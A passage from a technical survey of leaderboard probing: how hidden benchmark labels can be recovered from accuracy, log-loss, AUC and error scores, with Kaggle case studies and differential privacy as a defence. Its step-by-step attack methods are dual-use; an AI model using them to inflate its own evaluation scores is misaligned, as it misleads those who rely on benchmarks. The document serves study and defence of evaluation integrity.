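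Rounding the scores is a particularly weak obstacle to recovering the labels. On the 1,000-item test with whole-point scores, an attacker can submit 2,000 random lists and fit the labels by least squares, the standard method for estimating unknowns from inexact equations. The rounding errors mostly cancel out, leaving each estimate with a standard error of about 0.09. Rounding each estimate to 0 or 1 will then almost certainly recover all 1,000 labels.

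An adaptive attacker needs only about half as many submissions, and coarser rounding does not stop them. They start with two lists whose rounded scores differ, such as random guesses and a real model's predictions. If the first list is changed into the second, one item at a time, the rounded score must change at some step, and the attacker can find that step by binary search in about ten submissions. This gives them a list on a rounding boundary, where one fewer correct answer lowers the announced score. Changing any single prediction on that list then reveals whether it was right, so the one-at-a-time method works again, using one submission per label.

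Random noise defeats this trick by blurring the boundary, but if the noise is independent for each score, it still averages out over many submissions. Even with a standard deviation of √n items, or 3.2 percentage points on the 1,000-item test, submitting 10,000 random lists and applying least squares would recover about 93% of the labels. To keep the labels secret, the organiser has to add more noise as the number of allowed submissions grows.

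## Why do log-loss, AUC and average error give away more?

An accuracy score counts every correct prediction equally, so it can show how many labels in a group are yes but not which ones. Many contests ask for numbers instead of labels, such as the probability that a patient has a disease or the number of seconds until an earthquake. The submitter can then make each item affect the score by a different amount. If one item can raise the score by 1, a second by 2 and a third by 4, a rise of 5 must come from the first and the third.

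### One log-loss score for three labels

Log-loss is a common metric for predicted probabilities. For each item, the organiser computes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the submission gave to the correct label. The score is the average of these numbers, and lower is better. A probability of 0.9 for the correct label gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.01 gives 4.6.

*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that builds predictions from prime numbers. The attacker assigns a different prime p to each item and submits p/(1 + p) as the probability of "yes". With three items and the primes 2, 3 and 5, the attacker submits 2/3, 3/4 and 5/6, and each of the eight possible answer keys gives a different score.

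| Hidden labels | Primes of the yes items, multiplied | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 1.426 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.195 |
| 010 | 3 | 1.059 |
| 001 | 5 | 0.889 |
| 110 | 6 | 0.828 |
| 101 | 10 | 0.658 |
| 011 | 15 | 0.523 |
| 111 | 30 | 0.292 |

The attacker can decode a score without the table. The three predictions have denominators 3, 4 and 6, which multiply to 72, and 72·exp(−3 × score) equals the product in the middle column. A score of 0.523 gives 15, which is 3 × 5, so the second and third labels are yes. The method works for any number of items because every whole number has only one factorisation into primes. The eight scores all remain different even when rounded to one decimal place, whereas accuracy on three items has only four possible values.

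### Weights with distinct sums

Primes are one way to meet a more general requirement. If the attacker submits probability q for an item, changing its hidden label from no to yes lowers the total loss by ln(q/(1 − q)). The attacker can set this amount, the item's weight, to any value by choosing q. In the example, the weights are ln 2, ln 3 and ln 5. The score identifies the answer key as long as no two sets of items have the same total weight, a property called distinct subset sums.

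Powers of two have this property as well. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, multiplied by ln 2, which means submitting probabilities of 2/3, 4/5, 16/17, 256/257 and so on. The total weight of the yes items, divided by ln 2, is then a whole number whose binary digits, read from right to left, are the labels. If it is 13, or 1101 in binary, the first, third and fourth items are yes. The possible scores are also evenly spaced, while those from the prime method bunch together as the test grows.

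Other metrics that take probabilities have the same weakness. With squared error, an item adds (1 − q)² to the total error if its label is yes and q² if it is no, and these differ by 1 − 2q. Predictions of 1/4, 3/8 and 7/16 therefore give weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that a broad family of loss functions allows this kind of recovery, including squared error and the versions of log-loss used to train neural networks.

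Suppose an organiser adds noise to the score but always announces a value within τ of the true one. The attacker can then be sure of recovering every label if and only if the losses of any two answer keys differ by more than 2τ. If two losses differ by 2τ or less, an announced score can be within τ of both, and the attacker cannot tell which key is right.

With log-loss, the attacker can in theory always meet this condition by making every weight larger. A wrong prediction that is close enough to 0 or 1 adds so much to the loss that the noise becomes negligible. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore prove that one submission can recover any number of yes/no labels under any bounded noise, provided that both sides can calculate with unlimited precision.

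### Why one submission is not enough in practice

Both methods need far more precision than is usually available. For 1,000 labels, the powers-of-two method requires a last prediction so close to 1 that writing it as a decimal would take about 10³⁰⁰ nines. The prime method's predictions are less extreme, because the thousandth prime is only 7,919, but its score needs about 300 decimal places to distinguish 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answer keys. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, and contests often publish five decimals or fewer.

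The attacker therefore works in batches, using distinct weights for a few items and submitting a probability of 1/2 for all the others. An item with probability 1/2 has a loss of ln 2 whether its label is yes or no, so the attacker can subtract those items' losses and decode the batch as if it were a tiny test.

Aggarwal and colleagues tried the prime method with standard 64-bit numbers. A single submission always recovered the labels of tests with up to 10 items and never those of tests with more than 47. With one submission for every five items, the method recovered all the labels of simulated tests with up to 10,000 items. It also recovered all 25,000 labels of a set of film reviews, in about 50 milliseconds of computing time. The researchers did not look for the fewest submissions that would work.

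Contests usually also limit how extreme a prediction can be. A typical rule replaces any probability below 10⁻¹⁵ with 10⁻¹⁵, so that predicting 0 for the correct label does not produce an infinite loss. No weight can then exceed about 34.5, so in a test of 1,000 items a single label can change the average by at most 0.0345. The smallest weight in a batch must still change the average by one unit in the last published decimal. For yes/no labels and powers-of-two weights, the number of submissions needed depends on rounding as follows.

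| Published decimals | Labels read per submission | Submissions for 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 84 |
| 4 | 9 | 112 |
| 3 | 6 | 167 |
| 2 | 2 | 500 |
| 1 | 0 | method fails |

An attacker with exact accuracy scores would need at least 101 submissions for the same test, and the explicit construction in the previous section takes 256. Log-loss with five decimals requires fewer than either, and the attacker can decode the scores with a pocket calculator. Rounding helps the organiser much more with log-loss than with accuracy, although a patient attacker could still look for predictions near a rounding boundary.

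The limit on predictions also weakens the result about noise. If no label can move the score by more than 0.0345 and the score has random errors of up to 0.02 in either direction, one score may fail to reveal even a single label, because some announced scores fit either label. In the experiments by Aggarwal and colleagues, which had no such limit, a single submission recovered only six labels when the errors were as large as 1.

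### A perfect score without a classifier

*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) describes a log-loss attack carried out in a real contest, Kaggle's Intel & MobileODT Cervical Cancer Screening competition. Contestants built classifiers to sort images of the cervix into three categories. In the first stage, the test set had 512 images. Each contestant could make five submissions a day, and Kaggle announced the log-loss on all 512 images without adding noise.

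Whitehill searched at random instead of using primes or powers of two. He drew about 10,000 random sets of predictions for a batch of images and kept the set whose two closest possible losses were furthest apart. A batch of six images has 3⁶ = 729 possible answer keys. In the best set he found, the two closest keys differed by 0.0015 in average loss over the batch, or about 0.000018 in the announced score. Rounding to five decimals shifts a score by at most 0.000005, so each key still gave a different rounded score. (Whitehill gives 0.0061 as an upper limit on the errors in the batch losses and says this is less than half the gap, so 0.0061 is probably a misprint.) He never found a set with a large enough gap for seven images.

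He tested his code on single images with two submissions, then used batches of four for 30 submissions and batches of six after that. For each submission, a program tried every possible key for the batch and picked the one that matched the score. He included the recovered labels in the next submission, so his leaderboard position improved during the attack. After 98 rounds he had all 512 labels and a log-loss of 0.00000, without having trained a classifier. This put him fourth out of 848. Several other contestants also had a perfect score, and Kaggle apparently ranked ties by submission time, according to the published version of the paper (Whitehill, 2018).

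Better weights would have reduced the number of submissions needed. With three possible labels, the attacker can make the first image's label add 0, 1 or 2 units to a base loss, the second image's 0, 3 or 6, the third's 0, 9 or 18, and so on. Each digit of the added total, written in base three, then gives one image's label. With five published decimals and the usual limit on predictions, this would have recovered eight labels per submission and all 512 in 64 submissions. With exact accuracy scores, no method could always have recovered all 512 labels from fewer than 91 submissions.

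In the second stage, Kaggle released a test set about four times as large, which included the original 512 images. The leaderboard showed scores on only those 512 until the stage ended, so Whitehill kept his perfect score until then. The final ranking used the whole set, and he dropped to 225th because he had submitted a probability of 1/3 for every category on the new images. His final log-loss must have been about 0.82, compared with 1.10 for someone who submitted 1/3 everywhere. The recovered labels still helped him because the final ranking included the images on which Kaggle had already announced scores.

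More often, the public score covers a fixed part of the test set that the organiser does not disclose. Whitehill extended the attack to this case. The attacker submits 1/3 for every label, then changes the predictions for a single image. If the score changes, the image is in the public part, and the attacker can work out from the size of the change how many images the score covers. In later batches, the program considers four possibilities for each image instead of three, because the image may be private, or public with any of the three labels.

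Whitehill simulated the attack on 2,048 images, 512 of them public. He used batches of four, which took 512 submissions in addition to the first few. The attack got 93.6% of the labels right when scores had five decimals, 59.4% with three and 38.8% with one, while guessing would get about 33%. He used the same predictions at every level of rounding. An attacker could do better against coarsely rounded scores by using smaller batches, but would need more submissions.

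### AUC and the order of the predictions

AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well a submission ranks yes items above no items. It is the share of all pairs of one yes item and one no item in which the yes item has the higher prediction, with ties counting as half. Random predictions score about 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Only the order of the predictions matters, so the attacker cannot give an item more weight by making its prediction more extreme.

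A single AUC can reveal a whole answer key. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) gives an example with four items, predictions of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and an AUC of exactly 0.75. AUC is the fraction of yes-no pairs in which the yes item has the higher prediction. With one yes item and three no items, or the reverse, there are three pairs, so the AUC can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. So there must be two of each, which gives four pairs, with exactly one in the wrong order. Only the key 1010 fits. An AUC of 1 would have revealed less, since it fits three keys: 0010, 0110 and 1110.

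On larger tests, a high AUC reveals the labels at the two ends of the ranking if the attacker knows how many items of each kind there are. Whitehill considers a test with 45 "no" items and 55 "yes" items, on which a submission has an AUC of 0.985. Of the 2,475 pairs of a "no" and a "yes" item, 37 are in the wrong order. If one of the seven lowest-ranked items were a "yes", it would rank below at least 39 "no" items, which would put more than 37 pairs in the wrong order, so all seven must be "no". By the same argument, the 17 highest-ranked items must all be "yes". The attacker can add these items to the training data, which is especially useful if the test data come from a different population than the training data.

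The items in the middle are much harder to determine from one AUC. Whitehill proves a lower bound on the number of answer keys that fit a given AUC. For an AUC of 0.9 on 1,000 items, the bound is about 6 × 10¹⁹. In a simulation with 16 items, he listed all 65,536 keys, discarded those that did not fit the announced AUC and averaged the rest, weighting each by its probability under his model. The averages made a slightly better submission than the original predictions, with the largest gains when the original AUC was close to 0.5. *How Does Knowledge of the AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-truth Labelings?* (2017) gives an exact way to count the keys that fit and an efficient way to list them. For a given AUC, the number of keys that fit can fall as the test grows, up to a certain size. The method requires the AUC as an exact fraction, which usually can't be recovered from a rounded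 score on a large test.

Several AUC scores are far more revealing, because an attacker can use ties to turn AUC into the spring scale of the previous section. They submit 1 for a chosen group of items and 0 for all the others. If the group contains a of the test's n₁ yes items and b of its n₀ no items, the AUC is

1/2 + (a/n₁ − b/n₀)/2.

If the group contains a single item, the AUC is above 1/2 when that item is a yes and below 1/2 when it is a no, and its distance from 1/2 gives the number of items with that label. After that, each exact AUC gives the number of yes labels in any group the attacker chooses. The coin-weighing schemes then recover 1,000 labels from about 256 scores, as they do with accuracy.

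Publishing two metrics together also makes the answer key easier to recover. In an example from Aggarwal and colleagues, three items have predictions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Log-loss is the same for the keys 000 and 011, and for 100 and 111. Some keys also share an AUC. But each key has a different pair of scores, and two significant digits are enough to tell the pairs apart.

An attacker can also use AUC scores to learn about the input variables instead of individual labels. In *dont overfit ii my first place solution*, zachmayer describes obtaining public AUCs for all 300 variables in Kaggle's Don't Overfit II contest. Each AUC shows how well one variable alone separates yes from no. The winning formula gave these AUCs 89% of the weight in setting each variable's coefficient, and AUCs from the training data 11%. A variable that predicts the public labels is likely to predict the private ones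 too, whereas random lists of predictions gain nothing on private items. The probing helped win the contest, though it also left a gap of almost four points between the public score of 0.923 and the private score of 0.886.

### Reading 30 flags from one average error

Contests that ask for quantities instead of labels often score entries by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predictions and the true values. *How to LB probe on Kaggle*, a competitor's account in Towards Data Science, explains how a team used this metric to reach first place among 4,500 teams on the public leaderboard of the LANL Earthquake Prediction contest.

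Los Alamos National Laboratory and its partners hosted the contest, which used a sound recording of laboratory earthquakes. Contestants received 2,624 short segments of the recording and had to predict for each one how many seconds remained before the next quake. The public score covered 13% of the segments, but Kaggle did not disclose which ones or exactly how many. Each team could make two submissions a day.

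The team first predicted 10 for every segment, which scored 5.982, and then 20 for every segment, which scored 15.982. The difference was exactly 10, so no public segment had a true value above 10. Next, they predicted 10,000 for 60 random segments and 10 for the rest. This raised the error by 9,990 for each public segment among the 60. The score rose by 287.069 from the all-10 score, which matches 10 of 348 public segments being among the 60. No other whole numbers fit if about 13% of the segments are public.

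To find out which segments were public, they used powers of two. They predicted 10 for all but 30 segments, and for those they predicted

10 + 0.348 × 2ⁱ, with a different whole number i for each.

Because all these predictions were above every true value, raising one raised its error by the same amount. The organiser divided the total error by 348, so a public segment with number i added 0.001 × 2ⁱ to the score, and a private segment added nothing. The rise over 5.982, counted in thousandths and written in binary, therefore had one digit for each segment. A rise of 0.005, which is 5 thousandths or 101 in binary, would mean that segments 0 and 2 were public and the others private.

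This took 88 submissions, or 44 days. Kaggle evidently did not cap the predictions, some of which exceeded 180 million seconds, or nearly six years, for quakes at most ten seconds away. This allowed 30 flags to be read at a time from a score published to three decimals. Capping predictions at, say, 20 seconds would have reduced that to five.

The same trick could not reveal the true times. When a prediction is above every possible true time, changing it affects the score by the same amount whatever the true time is. When it is within the possible range, the true time can change the score by only a few hundredths. The team could have set one public segment at a time to 0 and calculated its true time from the change in score, but this would have taken 348 submissions.

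They narrowed down the possible times in another way. A forum post had pointed out that the data probably came from an experiment in a published article, which included a picture of the recording that also appeared to show the test period. The team submitted 13 different constant predictions and used the scores to estimate how the public values were distributed. Times below 4.5 seconds were about twice as common as times between 4.5 and 9.72 seconds. They concluded that the public part consisted of two continuous stretches of the recording, one counting down from 9.72 seconds and the other from 4.5. This gave them 348 evenly spaced times, and they only had to match each time to a segment.

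For this they used mixed integer programming, an optimisation method in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. The program matched each segment to one time so that the errors of earlier submissions agreed as closely as possible with their announced scores. Among similar matchings, it favoured those that an ordinary model trained on the sound data rated as likely. The team submitted the resulting times and added the score they received as a new constraint. A correct matching would have scored 0, so any other score gave information about the errors in the matching.

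By the end, the program used the scores of 353 submissions. The team had downloaded 261 of these from other contestants' public notebooks, so a daily limit on submissions did not limit how many scores it could use. Each run took several hours, and its fit to the scores was still off by 0.003 on average.

The team had time for only 17 such submissions. The first scored 1.641, the fourth beat the team's best ordinary model with 1.304, and the tenth took first place with 1.231. The best reached 1.080. On the last day of the contest, the program also predicted the public scores of ordinary submissions so well that the team used it to compare candidates for the final ranking without submitting them.

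Towards Data Science gives no private score or final rank for the team. Datanami's *Machine-Learning Competition Boosts Earthquake Prediction Capabilities* (2019) reports that three teams shared the $50,000 prize. The matched times covered only the 348 public segments and did not help predict the other 2,276, which decided the final ranking. The probing may have helped indirectly with those, since the two public stretches suggested that the private segments came from the continuous recording between them.

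## What can be learned when the test inputs are hidden too?

To recover the labels, a submitter who sends in a list of predictions needs to know only each input's position in the list. Whitehill recovered all 512 labels in the cervical cancer contest without downloading the training or test data. Organisers can make this harder by keeping the inputs secret too and running submitted models themselves. Massaron and Banachewicz explain that Kaggle began holding back test data in some contests so that participants could not scrutinise it. Aggarwal and colleagues write that the owner of a sensitive dataset may consider the inputs as private as the labels.

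Hiding the test inputs only works if the model's maker does not see them when the model runs. To test some commercial models, the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks, has to send the test tasks through the makers' servers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) therefore lists 120 unpublished tasks as carrying some risk of leakage and another 120 as fully private. In a confidential audit, secure two-party inference prevents this kind of leak.

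A submitted model is a rule that gives an answer for every possible input, so it can treat item 17 differently from the others only if it can recognise item 17. The easiest way to recognise an item is by its position. Acharya and Suresh point out that if the organiser always evaluates the items in the same order, a model with access to each item's number can ignore the input and answer by number. Every attack on lists of answers then works on models too, including the log-loss attacks that recover several labels from one score.

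Shuffling the items does not help if the submission receives the whole test set at once, as a Kaggle notebook does, because the program can sort the inputs into the same order every time. To stop the program from identifying items by position, the organiser has to give the model one item at a time, in a new random order for each run, and prevent it from remembering earlier items. What a submitter can gain then depends on what they already know about the items.

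| Possible gain | What the submitter must already know | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A higher score | Nothing about the items | Theorem by Acharya and Suresh |
| The make-up of the test | A feature to test for | Simple arithmetic, used in contests |
| The identity of test items | A list of candidates and their labels | Group-testing theory, applied here to a toy case |

### A higher score from random rules

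The boosting attack needs random lists of predictions. The equivalent for models is a random rule, which assigns a fixed random label to every possible input. A hash function, a procedure that turns any input into a random-looking number, can provide this rule. For example, the model could compute this number from a photograph's pixels and output "yes" if it is even. The same photograph always gets the same label, and a different hash function gives a new rule.

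A random rule's answers on n different photographs are like n coin flips, so the attack works as it does with lists. The final submission is a model that runs all k rules, reverses the answers of the low-scoring ones, and takes a majority vote. With 1,000 rules and 1,000 yes/no items, it scores about 79%, as before, even though the attacker never sees a test item.

Acharya and Suresh prove more generally that their two attacks on tests with m labels keep the same guarantees, up to constant factors, when the attacker does not know the inputs. In the attack for small k, the attacker can no longer divide the test items into equal blocks, so they randomly assign every possible input to one of k − 1 blocks, and some blocks contain more test items than others. In the proof, Acharya and Suresh count the gain only from blocks with at least half the average number of items. Each block meets this condition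 with probability at least 1/2, so the guaranteed gain falls by no more than about half.

The attack for large k concentrates on a few items. Without the inputs, the attacker has to choose them at random from all possible inputs, with a probability that depends on the size of the test, n. Acharya and Suresh therefore assume that the attacker knows n. It is rarely secret, and an attacker can eventually work it out from exact accuracy scores because they are all multiples of 1/n.

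The simplest version of the attack uses a single score. The attacker submits a model that always answers "yes". If it gets at least half the items right, they keep it; otherwise they switch to one that always answers "no". On 1,000 labels chosen by coin flips, this gains 1.3 percentage points on average. Acharya and Suresh prove that no method can gain more than 1.6 points from one score, even if the attacker knows all the inputs.

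The extension to unknown inputs also assumes that all the test inputs are different. A rule gives identical inputs the same answer, so two copies with the same label act like one item that counts twice. The theorem does not cover repeated inputs, but the formula for the majority vote does. If a 1,000-item test consists of 500 inputs that each appear twice with the same label, it behaves like a 500-item test. A vote of 100 random rules would then score 64% instead of 60%, so this repetition helps the attacker. If the two copies have opposite labels, every rule gets one of them right and the attacker gains nothing from the pair.

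Hiding the inputs weakens the attack that changes one prediction at a time, because the attacker must submit a model instead of a list of predictions. For a test of 1,000 yes/no items, the closest equivalent is to divide all possible inputs into 1,000 random blocks and change the model's answer for one block at a time. About 37% of the blocks contain no test item, and about 26% contain more than one, whose labels the attacker cannot separate. Giving each block its more common label scores about 84%, compared with 100% when the attacker can submit a list.

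An attacker can also start from two real models without seeing the inputs. The submitted model runs both and uses a hash function to choose which prediction to return for each input. The ImageNet attack by Feldman and colleagues, which gained 3 points by focusing on the images a model was least confident about, could work similarly because a submitted model can measure its own confidence as it runs. The attacker would have to set the confidence threshold using other images.

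Random rules are useless when the answers are long. Each task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Even a three-by-three grid with ten possible colours per cell can be filled in a billion ways, so a random answer is practically never right.

Combining real programs could still raise the score. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report that the best entry in the 2020 contest solved only 20% of the hidden tasks, while all the entries together solved 49%. They cite this as evidence that brute-force search works too well on the benchmark. It also means that a participant who had all the teams' programs, and knew which one to use on each hidden task, could have more than doubled the best score.

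### The make-up of the test

To learn what kinds of items a test contains, a submitter needs a feature to look for, and the simplest is the label itself. A model that always answers "yes" has an accuracy equal to the share of yes labels. With log-loss, predicting the same probability for every item also reveals this share. If the predicted probability of yes is always 0.2, the score is 0.223 + 1.386s, where s is the share of yes labels, so a score of 0.500 means that 20% of the labels are yes.

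Participants used this method in Quora Question Pairs, a Kaggle contest that accepted lists of predictions. The course lecture *leaderboard probing and examples of rare data leaks* explains how they calculated the share of yes labels in the test set from the score of a constant prediction. They then rebalanced their training data to match that share, which greatly improved their leaderboard scores. Neither step requires the test inputs, so the method could also work in contests where participants submit models instead of predictions.

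For other features, the submitter compares two models whose answers differ on only one kind of input. Suppose an animal-recognition model gets 90% of a hidden test right. The submitter then enters a second version that gives an answer that is never correct, such as "teapot", whenever a photograph is dark enough to have been taken at night. If the score falls to 71%, the night photographs that the first version got right make up 19% of the test. If that version is right on 95% of the submitter's own night photographs, about 20% of the test photographs were probably taken at night.

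The comparison is less informative if the model can only answer yes or no and the owner knows nothing about the correct answers. Changing the answer for every night photograph from "yes" to "no" then reveals only the difference between the numbers of yes and no labels among those photographs. If the two numbers are equal, the score does not change, however many night photographs there are.

Keeping a private part of the test for the final ranking does not stop this kind of probing. If the organiser divided the test at random, the public and private parts have a similar make-up, so what the submitter learns about the public part also applies to the private part. The improvement can also be real, since retraining a model on more night photographs should make it better at night photographs in general. But if the test has an unusual mix of items, the model's score will overstate how well it does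 elsewhere.

Submitters can only test for features they have thought of. The organisers of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of game-like environments, therefore released public environments that do not cover all the mechanics in the private ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that this reduces the risk that developers will optimise for them.

### Finding particular items

To identify the test items themselves, a model owner needs a pool of candidates. The task then resembles group testing, which laboratories use to find a few infected blood samples among many. They test a mixture of several samples, and a negative result clears them all. An accuracy score gives more information than such a test because it shows how many members of a group are in the test set, not just whether any are.

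In this toy example, an owner has eight photographs, A to H, and knows that exactly two of them are in a hidden test of 100. There are 28 possible pairs. The owner's usual model labels all eight correctly and gets 90 of the 100 test items right. The owner then submits versions that deliberately mislabel some of the eight. Each mislabelled photograph that is in the test lowers the score by one, so each version scores 90, 89 or 88. Three scores have at most 3³ = 27 possible combinations, one fewer than the number of pairs, so the owner needs at least four altered versions to be sure of identifying the pair.

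Four are also enough if the owner chooses each group in light of the earlier scores. Here, C and D are in the test.

| Photographs mislabelled | Correct answers | Pairs still possible |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90 | 28 |
| A, B, C | 89 | 15 |
| A, D, E | 89 | 7 |
| B, D, F | 89 | 3 |
| A, B, F | 90 | 1 |

After the fourth score, the three remaining pairs are A and F, B and E, and C and D. Mislabelling A, B and F would reduce the number of correct answers by two for the first pair, one for the second and none for the third, so the last score is enough to identify the pair.

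With many candidates, this is the coin-weighing problem again, where the candidates in the test are the false coins. If 100 of 10,000 candidates are in the test, the bit count gives a minimum of 121 scores, and the leading term of Bshouty's adaptive method is 200. An owner who only wants to know whether one particular photograph is in the test needs one extra score. These numbers assume exact scores and correct labels for all the candidates. If the usual model already gets a test photograph wrong, mislabelling it again does not change the score, so the photograph remains undetected.

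Needing labels is usually a minor obstacle, because an owner can label most photographs by hand. In an audit that hides its inputs, the secret is therefore the items rather than the labels, which are the secret in a competition that publishes its inputs. Some labels can't be added by hand, such as those in a medical test that come from later examinations of the patients.

A cheating scandal in a Kaggle contest shows how valuable it is to know the test items. Participants had to predict how quickly pets listed on the Malaysian site PetFinder.my would be adopted. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that the winning team had obtained the test data, probably by scraping it from Kaggle or PetFinder.my, and had built answers into its program. The program scored 0.912 out of 1, but Benjamin Minixhofer, the participant who discovered the fraud,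 calculated that it would have scored about 0.43 without the answers and placed about 100th. The team did not work out the items from its scores, but anyone who did would have had the same advantage if they could also find the answers.

Group testing fails when the organiser has written new items that are not in any pool, because the owner has no candidates to mislabel. The owner could still try to narrow an item down by its properties, such as whether its first letter comes before M, but this takes far more information. Picking out 100 items from 10,000 candidates takes about 8 bits per item, while a new 300-letter question contains roughly 300 bits, using a common estimate of one bit per letter of English text. Recovering 100 such questions would take at least 4,500 exact scores, compared with 121 for the 100 items from the pool. Photographs would take even more, because they contain far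 more information than short texts.

Chollet and colleagues put newly written tasks mainly in the hidden parts of ARC-AGI-2 and kept already public tasks public. Some contests go further and use items that do not exist yet when participants submit their models. In Kaggle's Optiver contest, participants predicted the closing prices of hundreds of Nasdaq stocks. According to *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025), the final ranking used real market data from after the submission deadline.

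### Probing in code competitions

Published accounts of probing are much less detailed for code competitions than for contests that accept lists. One team in BirdCLEF 2021, a contest to recognise bird calls in recordings, wrote in *Recognizing bird species in diverse soundscapes under weak supervision* (2021) that participants can learn very little about the hidden data beyond the public score, which covered 35% of it. The team relied on a small set of similar recordings from the organisers to find out what the test recordings were like.

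Others have used the score to learn about the data. In Towards Data Science's *Kaggle hacking* (2022), a participant describes debugging a submission and testing a simple hypothesis against a hidden dataset. This is the same kind of probing as in the night-photograph example, and it does not require identifying any items.

The Optiver contest had a gap between public and final scores, but its cause is unclear. Bönisch and Losaria found that public scores became almost perfect during the contest, while final scores, which used later market data, improved only slightly. They conclude that participants can easily overfit a fixed public test set. However, they do not report that anyone probed the test set, and stock prices may also have become harder to predict after the deadline.

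ARC-AGI-1 is the most prominent case where organisers have worried about this kind of leak. Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 hidden tasks for their leaderboards, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that participants received about 10,000 scores on them. They argue that participants could learn about the hidden tasks, deliberately or not, by seeing which changes to their programs raised the score. For example, if adding a routine for puzzles with falling objects raises the score by one task, the hidden set probably contains such a puzzle.

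*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes the information in each score as tiny but not zero, and *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the 10,000 scores as an example of a slow leak. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) says only that the benchmark's creators "speculate" about the leak. The total of 10,000 also overstates what any one participant could have learned, because the scores were spread across many teams and a score is of little use to someone who does not know which program earned it. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers nevertheless switched from one set of hidden tasks to two, one for leaderboard scores during the contest and one for the final ranking.

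## How often can a test set be reused if its answers carry noise?

Differential privacy, a definition that computer scientists developed to protect individuals in databases, lets an organiser calculate how much random noise to add to scores for a given number of submissions. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues first used it to keep results valid when an analyst chooses each question based on earlier answers, in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014).

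### The definition

Take a scoring procedure M that involves some randomness, and two test sets S and S′ that differ in a single item. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set Z of possible announcements,

Pr[M(S) ∈ Z] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ Z] + δ.

The parameter ε limits how much replacing one item can change the probability of any announcement. With ε = 0.1, no probability can rise by more than about 10.5%. The parameter δ is a small allowance for rare announcements that break this limit. An exact accuracy score falls far short of this definition. If replacing one item changes the number of correct answers from 900 to 901, the probability of announcing "900" drops from 1 to 0, so the definition would hold only with δ = 1.

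The simplest private score is the accuracy plus a random number from the Laplace distribution with scale b, whose density at x is proportional to exp(−|x|/b). Replacing one of n items moves the accuracy by at most 1/n, which changes the probability density of any announced score by a factor of at most exp(1/(bn)). Setting b to 1/(εn) therefore makes the score (ε, 0)-private. For 1,000 items and ε = 0.1, b is 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points.

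Two properties make the definition suitable for repeated testing, as *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) explains. The first is that nothing a participant calculates from private answers can be less private than the answers themselves, and this includes the next model they submit. The second is that the privacy losses of successive answers add up in a predictable way, even if each submission depends on earlier answers. In the simplest version of this rule, k answers with parameter ε have a total parameter of kε. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use a sharper version, in which the total is

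√(2k·ln(1/δ′))·ε + kε(e^ε − 1)

at the price of adding a small δ′ to δ. For 10,000 answers with ε = 0.001 and δ′ = one in a million, the simple rule gives 10 and the sharper one 0.54. When ε is small, the total grows with the square root of the number of answers, because the losses partly cancel like random errors.

### Why private answers prevent overfitting

Suppose a participant has used private scores to arrive at a final model. If the organiser had swapped any one test item for another before the contest began, the original item would be fresh data, and the final model would get it right with a probability equal to its true accuracy. Because the scores are private, the swap hardly changes the probability of arriving at any particular model. In the real contest, the chance of getting the item right is therefore at most e^ε times the expected true accuracy, plus δ. The expected overfitting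 gap is at most e^ε − 1 + δ, or about 5 percentage points for ε = 0.05 and a tiny δ.

This argument limits only the average gap. The transfer theorem gives a guarantee that holds with high probability for every answer. It covers any query that averages a number between 0 and 1 over the test items, such as accuracy. *Sampling Without Compromising Accuracy in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) gives it with explicit constants. Suppose a procedure answers k adaptively chosen queries and meets two conditions:

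- it is (α/64, αβ/32)-differentially private;
- with probability at least 1 − αβ/16, all its answers are within α/8 of the values on the test set.

If the answers are private and close to the values computed on the test set, then with probability at least 1 − β they are all within α of the values expected on fresh data.

Bassily and colleagues proved this version in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015). They imagine about 1/β copies of the whole contest, each with its own test set, and a monitor that picks the query with the largest gap across all of them. If a single contest produced a bad gap with probability above β, the monitor would usually find one. But the monitor only processes private answers, so its choice is private too, and the argument about averages rules out a large expected gap.

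The original theorem of 2014 required a δ of about (β/k)^(1/α), while the newer theorem of Bassily and colleagues requires only αβ. For k = 1,000 queries, with α and β both 0.05, this raises the required δ from 10⁻⁸⁶ to 0.0025. Because the noise grows only with the square root of ln(1/δ), this large change in δ cuts the noise by a factor of about six, leaving out other constants.

### From n to n²

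According to *The Generic Holdout*, a dataset of n items supports a number of queries exponential in n if the analyst fixes them in advance, but only on the order of n if the analyst chooses each query after seeing exact answers to earlier ones. Adding noise to the answers raises the limit for adaptive queries to the order of n².

The square comes from how privacy losses accumulate. If the organiser can tolerate an error of τ, each answer can carry noise of about τ, which gives a privacy loss of about 1/(τn). The loss for k answers is about √k/(τn), and the gap stays near τ as long as this total is at most τ. Solving for k gives τ⁴n² queries, apart from constants and logarithms. With exact answers, the boosting attack produces a gap of order √(k/n), which reaches τ after about τ²n queries.

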